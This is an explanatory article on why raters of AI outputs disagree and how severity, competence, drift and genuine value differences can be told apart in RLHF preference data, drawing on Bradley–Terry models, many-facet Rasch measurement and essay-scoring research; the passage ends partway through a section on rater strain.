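# Telling rater severity and competence apart from real value differences in alignment data

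## Why do people who rate AI outputs disagree, and why does the reason matter?

Alignment data are judgements of an AI system's outputs, which developers use to train or test the system. The system is usually a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request. The judgements come from raters, who may be hired workers, specialists, ordinary users or other AI models. Raters often disagree about the same reply because some are harsher than others, some do not read the material, some lack the knowledge to judge it, and some hold different views about what makes a reply good. Developers need to respond differently to each of these causes, but scores alone do not show which one produced a disagreement.

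Alignment data mostly take three forms. A rater may score an answer, often from 1 to 5, give it a safety label such as "harmful" or "acceptable", or pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers commonly train on the comparisons and keep the scores as supplementary information, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). They use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second AI model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure, called RLHF, is now one of several stages in building a chat model. It is not publicly known how much of the data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI raters.

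### From choices to a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer *i* a number *r*<sub>i</sub>, its latent quality. "Latent" means that nobody observes the number directly; analysts infer it from what raters do. The probability that a rater prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The formula is easier to read in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring *i* to *j* are *r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>. If two answers are equally good, the log-odds are 0 and each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A quality gap of 1.1 means odds of 3 to 1, and a gap of 2.2 means 9 to 1.

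Developers estimate the qualities by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a value is the probability the model would give the observed data if that value were correct. Suppose four raters compare two answers and three pick the first. The probability of those four choices is 0.063 if the quality gap is 0, 0.105 if it is 1.1, and 0.081 if it is 2. A gap of 1.1 gives the highest probability of any gap, so it is the estimate.

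The formula has no term for the rater, so the estimate is 1.1 whether the fourth rater misread the answer, clicked at random or objected to it on principle. In standard RLHF, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes it, developers pool everyone's judgements and optimise against one learned reward.

Data also can't settle every number in such a model. A quantity is identified if no two of its values give the same probabilities to all possible data. In Bradley–Terry, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every quality changes no probability, so the differences in quality between answers are identified but their absolute levels are not. A similar problem arises when a model gives raters a severity, meaning a constant tendency to score lower than others whatever the output. Raising every answer's quality and every rater's severity by one point leaves the predicted scores unchanged,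 so no number of further ratings can distinguish the two versions. The analyst has to fix something by convention, for instance by setting the average severity to zero.

### How developers usually settle disagreements

With several judgements per answer, the simplest course is to take a majority vote on labels and choices or to average the scores. Many teams also discard raters or ratings that stand apart from the rest. To see whether this has helped, they measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would arise by luck:

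$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two raters give the same score, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A common variant, quadratically weighted kappa, penalises a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point one.

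NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, among the largest recent public collections of human preferences, illustrate the practice. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each answer and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. They kept the three ratings that agreed best. Their vendor removed the work of raters whom it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently agreed little with others, and the team then cut the answers on which the remaining scores still differed by more than two points. Together, these steps removed about half of all the ratings. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, rose for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 and finally to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise, but keeping the ratings that agree raises kappa whatever the discarded ratings contained.

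The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar filter to pairwise choices and reaches a weighted kappa of 0.89. It excludes pairs on which even the three closest ratings lay far apart, on the grounds that either the task was "overly subjective" or the raters had missed something important. The filter treats these two very different causes of disagreement the same way.

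### From noise to information

For a long time, machine learning had little reason to separate differences in rater severity and competence from differences in values. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe an older paradigm in which each item has one true label and disagreement signals a confusing task or a poor rater. They attribute part of its influence to confusion between two meanings of "bias". A rater whose scores lie far from the group average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If that rater knows the affected community better than the others do, the average may be what reflects prejudice. They cite interviews by Kapania and colleagues in which practitioners "were unable to distinguish minority opinions from 'noise'". The newer approach, perspectivism, treats variation between raters as information worth keeping.

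Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, recovered the individual judgements behind two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including those that HelpSteer2 had filtered out. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. The team then read a sample of these pairs from each dataset and coded the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Differing tastes in length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample. Ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 14% of the MultiPref sample. The coders agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6), so the percentages are rough, but differing tastes clearly played a part more often than errors did.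 Reward models trained on these data still predicted clear winners for the contested pairs.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found disagreement in 85.3% of cases when 1,095 people in the United States and Germany scored answers on gender-related topics. That figure counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, a much lower bar than Zhang and colleagues used. The team also trained models on these ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did, but it also left roughly three training labels per answer.

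Some raters are still careless. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. An answer that a rater cannot reproduce does not express a lasting point of view. Fleisig and colleagues expect perspectivism to see limited use unless its proponents find ways to check quality without discarding dissent. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey (2025) observes that few models try to separate poor-quality ratings from dissent.

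### Five raters and six answers

In an invented example, five raters score six answers from 1 to 5. Answers 1 to 4 differ obviously in quality, from correct and clear to muddled and wrong. Answers 5 and 6 reply to a user who is planning a legal but dangerous solo climb. Answer 5 states the risks and then helps with the plan, while answer 6 refuses to help and presses the user to give up the climb.

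| Rater | Ans. 1 | Ans. 2 | Ans. 3 | Ans. 4 | Ans. 5 | Ans. 6 | Mean | Correlation with A | Kappa with A | Weighted kappa with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | – | – | – |
| B (severe) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.71 |
| C (random) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| D (fixed) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
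| E (dissenter) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, regardless of how high or low the scores are. E's scores correlate perfectly with A's over the first four answers but only at 0.45 over all six. The drop comes entirely from answers 5 and 6, where E prefers protecting the user and A prefers respecting the user's choice. Their mean scores are the same, so E is no harsher than A.

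The choice of statistic matters a good deal. Plain kappa scores B about the same as C, who ranks the answers at random, and lower than D, who never looked at them, even though B ranks all six exactly as A does. Weighted kappa corrects B's score but still puts E well below B, and a team that dropped every rater under 0.5 would lose E along with C and D.

The disagreement over answers 5 and 6 also occurs outside this example. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists both the user's autonomy and the user's wellbeing as considerations to balance. Anthropic's position on legal but very dangerous activities is closer to A's: the model can voice concern but should respect that the decision belongs to the user. The public is more evenly divided. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports that people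 chose the option favouring autonomy 54% of the time when the stakes were low and 46% when they were high. A could easily have been the dissenter in a different sample of raters.

### Four kinds of rater, four remedies

C and D are careless raters. Their scores, whether random or fixed, carry no information about the answers, so the remedy is to remove them. A, B and E all put the four answers in the same strict order, but averaging over all five raters ties answers 1 and 2 at 4.0 and answers 3 and 4 at 2.6. Removing C alone restores the order.

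B is a miscalibrated rater, one who attends to the content but uses the scale differently from the others. Each of B's scores is one point below A's, so they should be adjusted, because removing them would throw away good evidence. Whole workforces may differ in this way. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one vendor mostly called an answer "better", while another vendor's raters mostly chose slight preferences and ties. HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that differences in training may explain this, though the second group also judged different and perhaps easier material.

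An unskilled rater reads the answers and tries to judge them correctly, but often gets them wrong. The table includes no such rater, but one might miss the mistake in answer 4 and give it a score of 4. This rater lacks competence, which is the probability or precision with which a rater reports the answer that a model treats as true. Training can raise competence, and where it cannot, the analyst can give the rater's scores less weight. Developers can also avoid giving raters material they lack the expertise to judge. The HelpSteer2 team filtered out programming requests for this reason, and for HelpSteer3-Preference NVIDIA required relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code.

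E is a principled dissenter, who pays attention to the content and judges it by a stable standard that differs from the majority's. Adding a constant to E's scores would not remove this difference, and further training would at best teach E to report other people's values. Such differences persist even among skilled raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated AI answers on mental health, describes their disagreement as "framework-based and normative".

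E's view should be represented, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways to do this. A model can set out the range of views that people hold, so that the climber hears both the case for going and the case against. It can follow whichever view a user or group specifies. Or it can give each answer about as often as the population would. All three require someone to have first recognised that E's scores express a view.

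The same person can fall into different categories on different responses, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual responses instead of raters. It would exclude or down-weight a response with no opinion behind it, treat one improvised on the spot with caution, and reserve pluralistic methods for genuine preferences. It also describes a case that looks very much like principled dissent, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both are careful and consistent, but they are answering different questions, so the instruction needs better wording. E might be such a rater, if "helpful" to E means keeping the user safe.

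### The precedent in essay marking

Exam boards faced much of this problem long before AI developers did. The human markers who grade essays differ in severity, but a candidate's grade should not depend on which marker they get. The boards' standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the marker together. AI researchers have begun to use it too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to judgements of hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and AI raters of summaries.

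The boards had one advantage, however, because an exam board decides what a good essay is, writes that into a rubric and trains its markers to apply it. A marker who consistently rewards something else is wrong by the board's definition, even if sincere. Raters of answers 1 to 4 are in much the same position. On answers 5 and 6, A and E disagree about the standard itself. A developer can impose a standard, as Anthropic does, and E's scores then depart from an instruction. But Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters given such instructions follow them or their own values.

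## How does essay-scoring research correct for harsh and lenient raters?

John Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model, the exam boards' tool for correcting harsh and lenient markers, in 1989. It extends a 1960 model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre added the rater and allowed for more than two scores. The version below follows the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes:

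$$\ln\frac{P(x_{nij}=k)}{P(x_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

Here *x*<sub>nij</sub> is the score that rater *j* gives output *n* on item *i*, and the left side is the log-odds that this score is *k* rather than *k* − 1. An item is a criterion, such as accuracy or coherence. The right side has four terms:

- *θ*<sub>n</sub> is the quality of the output.
- *α*<sub>j</sub> is the severity of the rater.
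- *δ*<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty of the item. High scores are rarer on a difficult item.
- *τ*<sub>k</sub> is the threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k*. When quality minus difficulty minus severity equals the threshold, the two scores are equally likely.

All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

The simplest case has one item and two scores, "poor" and "good", with difficulty and threshold both set to 0. With a rater of severity 0, an output of quality 1 has log-odds of 1 of getting "good", which is a 73% chance. With a rater of severity 1, its log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0, a 50% chance, and an output needs a quality of 2 to have a 73% chance. One logit of severity therefore cancels one logit of quality for every output, but the effect on the probability varies. At quality 4, the two raters' chances of giving "good" are 98% and 95%.

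### Correcting raters A and B

In the example of five raters and six answers, rater B scored every answer one point below rater A. If we measure severity in points and set the two raters' average to zero, A's severity is −0.5 and B's is +0.5. Adding each rater's severity to their scores gives both raters the same corrected scores of 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 1.5.

Suppose only B had scored answer 1 and only A had scored answer 2. Both answers would have a raw score of 4, but their corrected scores would be 4.5 and 3.5. The many-facet model makes the same kind of correction in logits. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a rater of severity 0 gives an output of quality 0 an average score of 3.0, and a rater of severity 2 gives it 2.0, so B would be about two logits harsher than A.

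If every rater scores every answer, correcting for severity shifts all the answers by the same amount without changing their ranking, so it would not break the tie that rater C's random scores caused between answers 1 and 2. Severity affects rankings when different raters score different answers, which is common in large projects. It also matters when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, such as a pass mark or a cut-off for training data.

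Eckes applied the model to a German-language exam in which 18 trained specialists scored essays by 307 candidates on a four-level scale, with two regular raters per essay. The harshest and most lenient raters differed by 4.64 logits. On the exam's own scale, the harshest would give an average essay 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23, a gap of more than one level. Eckes then replaced each candidate's raw average with a "fair average", the score the model expects from a rater of average severity. This changed the final level of 53 candidates, about one in six. One of them had been scored by the two harshest raters and moved up to the top level. No pair of raters had a higher weighted kappa than those two (0.67), so checking agreement between raters would not have revealed their severity.

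Training had not removed these differences. The guide repeats the testing researcher McNamara's advice to train raters to be consistent with themselves, then to accept the stable differences between them and compensate for those differences afterwards. Linacre held a similar view. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the documentation for Linacre's software, explains that the model treats a rater as an independent expert and not as a "scoring machine".

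### Harshness that all raters share

Setting the average severity to zero means the model can measure a rater's severity only relative to the rest of the panel. If A and B both became one point harsher, all their scores would fall by a point. The model's estimates of their severity would stay the same, and its estimate of every answer's quality would fall.

Centring raters on their own average can hide harshness they share. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and used existing human scores as the zero point. Eleven of the 12 models were harsher than the human scores. The full set ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, with an average of 88 below. Centring the models on their own average would preserve their order and the 219-point spread, but it would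 remove the 88 points of shared harshness from the results.

To measure harshness that all raters on a panel share, analysts need an outside reference, such as an anchor, which is an output or rater whose value they fix in advance. Sunkavalli used 100 essays that already had human scores as anchors, shifting each AI rater's scores by their average difference from the human scores. This removed most of the harshness but left a good deal of other error. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, or to 167 with only ten anchor essays. With a pass mark of 600, one especially harsh model had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the shift it wrongly failed 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%.

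Anchors also reflect the standard of whoever set them. The human scores in Sunkavalli's data came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset does not identify the markers, so nobody can check how harsh they were. The choice of zero point also limits which raters can be compared. *Rating the Raters* fixed its scale with human judgements before placing nine AI raters on it, so it could report that all nine flagged hate speech more readily than the median person. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits one model to its human raters and another to its AI raters, so each group has its own zero point.

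### Why raters need outputs in common

Centring settles one unknown constant. If the raters fall into groups that share no outputs, there is an unknown constant for each group. Suppose raters F and G score answers 7 to 9 and give them an average of 4, while raters H and I score answers 10 to 12 and give them an average of 3. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Quality of 7–9 | Quality of 10–12 | Severity of F and G | Severity of H and I |
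|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers, unequal raters | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Unequal answers, equal raters | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The lower-scoring answers are better | 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 |

In every row, quality minus severity is 4 for the first group and 3 for the second, and the four severities average zero. Hiring more raters within either group would not separate quality from severity. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection* describes the same problem with an examinee called Betty, whose top score may reflect her ability or her judges' leniency.

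A single shared answer would help distinguish these explanations. If F also scored answer 10, and that answer was typical of its group, the expected score would be 4 under the first explanation, 3 under the second and 5 under the third. One score is weak evidence, so a real project needs more overlap, but not much more. In the German exam, one rater scored two essays from the workload of each of the other 17. Without those 34 extra readings, the panel would have split into three unlinked groups.

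Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* notes that anchors can also join the groups. Otherwise, an analyst can assume that the groups of outputs are equally good on average, which is reasonable if the outputs were assigned at random. That assumption would be hard to defend for the two HelpSteer3-Preference workforces, which judged different material. Unless both workforces judged some of the same comparisons, nobody can separate the effect of the raters' habits from the effect of the material.

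### Checking whether a rater is consistent

A severity correction suits raters who are harsh in a steady way. To find those who aren't, analysts compare each score with the model's prediction. Let *x* be the score a rater gave, *e* the average score the model expects from that rater for that output, and *w* the variance the model expects around it. The standardised residual is

$$z = \frac{x - e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

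Two statistics summarise a rater's residuals over *N* scores:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2 \qquad\qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w}$$

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of 1. Higher values mean the rater is less predictable than the model allows, and lower values mean the rater is too predictable. Outfit counts all squared residuals equally, so one very surprising score can dominate it. Infit gives more weight to scores that were hard to predict beforehand.

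In the two-score case, *e* is the probability of "good" and *w* is *e*(1 − *e*). Suppose a rater scores ten outputs. Nine are borderline, with a 50% chance of "good", so each has a squared residual of 1 whichever score the rater gives. The tenth is excellent, with a 98% chance of "good", but the rater calls it "poor", which gives a squared residual of 49. Outfit is then (9 + 49)/10 = 5.8, while infit is 1.4.

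Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, treats infit and outfit values from 0.5 to 1.5 as good enough for measurement and values above 2 as damaging to it. Other researchers use a narrower range, from about 0.7 to 1.3. Severity by itself does not put a rater's values outside these limits, because the model already accounts for it. The harshest rater in the German exam, for example, had an infit of 0.93.

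These statistics react much more strongly to slips than to a different way of judging. In *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, Linacre and Wright (1994) list patterns of right and wrong answers to 16 questions, ordered from easy to hard. In the pattern they label carelessness, a test taker gets the easiest question wrong and the next eight right, which gives an outfit of 3.8 and an infit of 1.0. In the pattern they label special knowledge, a test taker gets only questions 1 to 4 and 9 to 12 right. The outfit is then 0.9 and the infit 1.3, both inside even the narrower band. The patterns come from test takers, but the same formulas apply to raters, so a rater with an unusual but consistent standard could pass a check that flags an ordinary rater for a single lapse.

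### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, another tool from educational testing, describes a whole set of scores instead of individual raters. It divides the variance of the scores into parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{score}} = \sigma^2_{\text{output}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}$$

The output part reflects differences in quality on which raters agree, and the rater part reflects differences in severity. Everything else goes into the remainder. Three pairs of raters from the earlier example give these estimates, with small negative ones set to zero as is customary:

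| Pair | Output | Rater | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (severe) | 1.47 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and E (dissenter) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A and C (random) | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |

The method estimates B's harshness as its own component, but E's principled disagreement and C's random scoring both end up in the remainder. When each rater scores each answer only once, the method can't separate the two.

Scoring each essay more than once separates a model's repeatable reactions to particular essays from random variation between runs. Sunkavalli had each model score each essay three times. Differences between essays and between their topics made up 60% of the variance, and differences in severity between models made up 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from individual models consistently scoring particular essays higher or lower than expected, and 7.8% came from a model scoring the same essay differently on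 different runs. A small interaction between models and topics accounted for the last 1%. With only one score per model per essay, the 14.3% and 7.8% would be combined and look like noise, though nearly two thirds of that variance was repeatable.

The components also show how much extra ratings would help. In a single score from one of these models, 60% of the variance reflects the essay. Averaging four scores from the same model raises that share only to 64%, because the model's severity and its particular reactions are the same each time. Averaging scores from four different models raises it to 86%. These figures don't account for harshness that all the models share.

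### OpenAI's summaries, scored again

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to data from an early RLHF experiment at OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters had scored, from 1 to 7, the coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality of news article summaries. The summaries came from 19 "policies", the paper's word for any way of producing a summary. Most policies were language models, but one was a human writer and another copied the first three sentences of the article. The paper reports 6,312 ratings, and gives 639 as the number of summaries in one place and as the number of articles in another.

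Agreement was modest among summaries rated by at least two people, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Kappa was modest partly because most raters gave many 7s, which makes chance matches common. Two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each policy, with separate thresholds for each rater. Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be harsh. Rater 10, one of the harsh raters, stood out because their thresholds were also unusually far apart.

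The correction changed how the policies ranked. Among the language models, T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average, followed by another model trained on examples and then one trained with RLHF. A statistical model with no rater terms moved the RLHF policy up to second. Under the many-facet model, that policy and a smaller RLHF policy both ranked above every other language model and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the policies because lenient raters had scored some and harsh raters had scored others.

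Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's own description of the data makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they saw, so a rater who was harsh by a constant amount would have lowered all 19 policies' scores together. A large change in the ranking must come mostly from something else. Raters may have been harsher on some policies than on others, as the estimates suggest. The separate fitting may also be responsible, since each of the 19 models has its own zero point and nothing in the ratings aligns them. The estimates are also rough, because there are only about 22 ratings for each combination of rater and policy, and few of them are low scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of rater model can change which system looks best, but it gives little reason to believe that the new ranking is right.

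A single model with policy as an additional term would have avoided the 19 zero points. The researchers tried one but could not estimate it because of "identification issues", probably because each summary belongs to only one policy. Adding a point to a policy's effect and subtracting a point from the quality of each of its summaries leaves the predictions unchanged. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes a remedy for the equivalent problem in exams where each candidate answers only one question. The analyst sets the average of each group to zero, so the group term captures the differences between groups. Doing the same for policies would have given each one a single estimate on a common scale.

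### What Rater 10's thresholds mean

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe centrality, the overuse of the middle of the scale, in two incompatible ways. In one passage, they write that raters who avoid high and low scores have thresholds close together. In another, they write that a large spread of thresholds indicates centrality, and they interpret Rater 10's results this way. Readers can tell from the equation which description is correct.

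For example, an output scored on a three-point scale might have a quality minus difficulty minus severity of 0. If the rater's thresholds are −1 and 1, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0 − (−1) = 1, and the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 0 − 1 = −1. The three scores then have relative weights of 1, *e* and 1, where *e* is about 2.72, so the middle score has a probability of 58%. With thresholds at −3 and 3, the weights are 1, *e*³ and 1, and the middle score's probability is 91%. With thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2, its probability is 38%.

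The same holds for a better output. If the net figure is 2, the rater with thresholds at −1 and 1 gives the top score 72% of the time. The rater with thresholds at −3 and 3 gives it 27% of the time and mostly gives the middle score. A wide gap between two thresholds makes the score between them more common. Uto and Ueno also show this in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*. Widely spread thresholds are therefore associated with centrality, and the passage about compressed thresholds reverses the relationship. On a seven-point scale, a large spread may also come from a wide gap near one end, so it helps to check which score the rater overuses.

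### One dimension and a constant

The basic model assumes that raters differ by a constant. Sunkavalli tested this with 11 AI raters on English essays that two trained people had scored independently. He sorted the essays by the first person's scores and compared the AI scores with the second person's, so that a chance error by one person would not look like a change in severity. On two of the four sets of essays, all 11 AI raters became harsher as the essays got better. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Adding one number to a rater's scores can't correct a bias that changes with essay quality.

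Uto and Ueno point out that the model also assumes all raters are equally consistent. It therefore gives C's random scores as much weight as A's. Models that estimate competence drop this assumption.

The model's other main assumption is that all outputs lie on one line from worse to better, and that every rater judges them along that line. Rasch's followers keep this assumption even when the data don't fit it. According to Winsteps, they believe that scores that don't fit the model give a distorted picture of the quality it measures, though those scores may reveal something important about something else.

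Rater E's scores are of this kind. E's average equals A's, so the model estimates the same severity for both. On answers 5 and 6, A gave a 4 and a 2, while E gave a 2 and a 4. With only these two raters, the model would estimate about 3 for both answers, a score neither rater gave. If three more raters joined who scored exactly as A does, the estimates would move to about 3.6 and 2.4. E's scores would then be 1.6 points away from the estimates and A's only 0.4, even though E's scores had not changed.

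## How are drift, halo and narrow use of the scale detected?

The many-facet model gives each rater a single severity, which stays the same over time and applies equally to every criterion and score. But real raters may drift, becoming harsher or more lenient as the work goes on. They may also show halo, where their scores on separate qualities move together more than the qualities themselves do, or centrality, where they overuse the middle of the scale. Analysts can add a term to the model for any of these effects, but the term only measures a pattern in the scores, and a rater with good reasons can produce the same pattern as a tired or lazy one.

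### Drift

To model drift, analysts divide the work into periods and estimate each rater's severity in each period, so *α*<sub>j</sub> becomes *α*<sub>jt</sub>. Linacre's *Rater misbehavior* similarly suggests adding the rating session to the model to find raters whose leniency varies between sessions.

The extra term brings back the identification problem. Suppose A's average score is 3.5 in week 1 and 3.0 in week 2, when A scores a different batch of answers. A may have become half a point harsher, or the second batch may be half a point worse. If other raters scored the same two batches, the model can estimate how A changed relative to them. But if everyone became harsher together, the model can't distinguish this from a worse batch.

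Some longitudinal models rely on assumptions to tell rater drift from change in the test takers. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Longitudinal Ratings* follows test takers over several occasions and holds each rater's behaviour fixed, so any rater drift would look like a change in the test takers. The paper also describes one model that assumes the two trends can be separated and another that does not address their confounding.

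A better solution is to put some old answers back into the queue as "seeds". Their quality has not changed, so if A now scores 20 of them half a point lower on average than before, A has probably become harsher. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* did this for a statewide exam, re-scoring the first year's tests before putting two years of results on one scale.

Studies of trained essay markers have often found little drift on average. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) compared markers in England's national English tests with an expert panel. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 of a mark below the panel and experienced markers 0.4 below. By the fifth check, the new markers had become more lenient by half a mark and the experienced ones by a quarter. Most other changes were not statistically significant. But the markers knew they could lose their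 jobs over poor results on these checks, so their everyday marking may have drifted differently. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a large testing programme in which accumulated drift changed students' results by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

A small average change across raters can hide larger changes in individuals. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual markers' characteristics were not stable, which made them hard to predict from one exam to the next.

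In the English tests, drift brought the markers closer to the panel, so it looks more like learning than fatigue if we accept the panel's marks as correct. Answers 5 and 6, about the solo climb, have no such standard. Suppose A scores answer 5 again a month later and gives it a 2 instead of a 4. A may be tired, or may have read about climbers who died and now agree with E. The seed shows that A's score changed, but not why. If A's opinion did change, a drift correction would raise A's later scores to match an opinion A no longer holds.

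Drift can also hide a real difference in values. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated markers' severity over five successive periods and found that they drifted towards the average. During the marking, supervisors were receiving feedback on severity and passing it on. If E received feedback like this, E might learn to score as the others do. E's misfit would shrink and the data would look cleaner, but they would no longer show that E's values differ.

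### New versions of AI raters

An AI rater can change suddenly when its developer replaces the model. Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, published in August 2026, measured this by having old and new versions of the same models score the same Portuguese essays. A change in the essays therefore cannot explain the results. Sunkavalli fixed his hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, although he kept the record of this in files he controlled.

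| Change of version | Average difference from human scores (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
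| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even with no change in their writing.

Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement with human scores does not. Kappa rose when a new version's average moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away, while the correlation never fell, so the changes in kappa seem to come mainly from severity. A team that looked only at kappa might have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 was a worse judge than Sonnet 4.5, although the two ranked the essays about equally well.

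Seeds also work well here. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. These tests can't show whether a change came from the model itself or from the software the provider uses to run it.

Changing the instructions can also change how severe raters are. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring rubric, the order of the AI raters from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed much more in English (0.56). A team that edits its prompt halfway through a project should check for drift, even if the model stays the same.

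### Raters under strain

Distressing work might also cause human raters to drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment or ratings to support it. Its numerical examples use invented values.

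Its argument starts from a simple mixture. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the usual probability that raters prefer a validating answer, *f* the share of judgements that raters make under strain, and *d* the amount by which strain raises the probability. The average probability in the data is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f d$$

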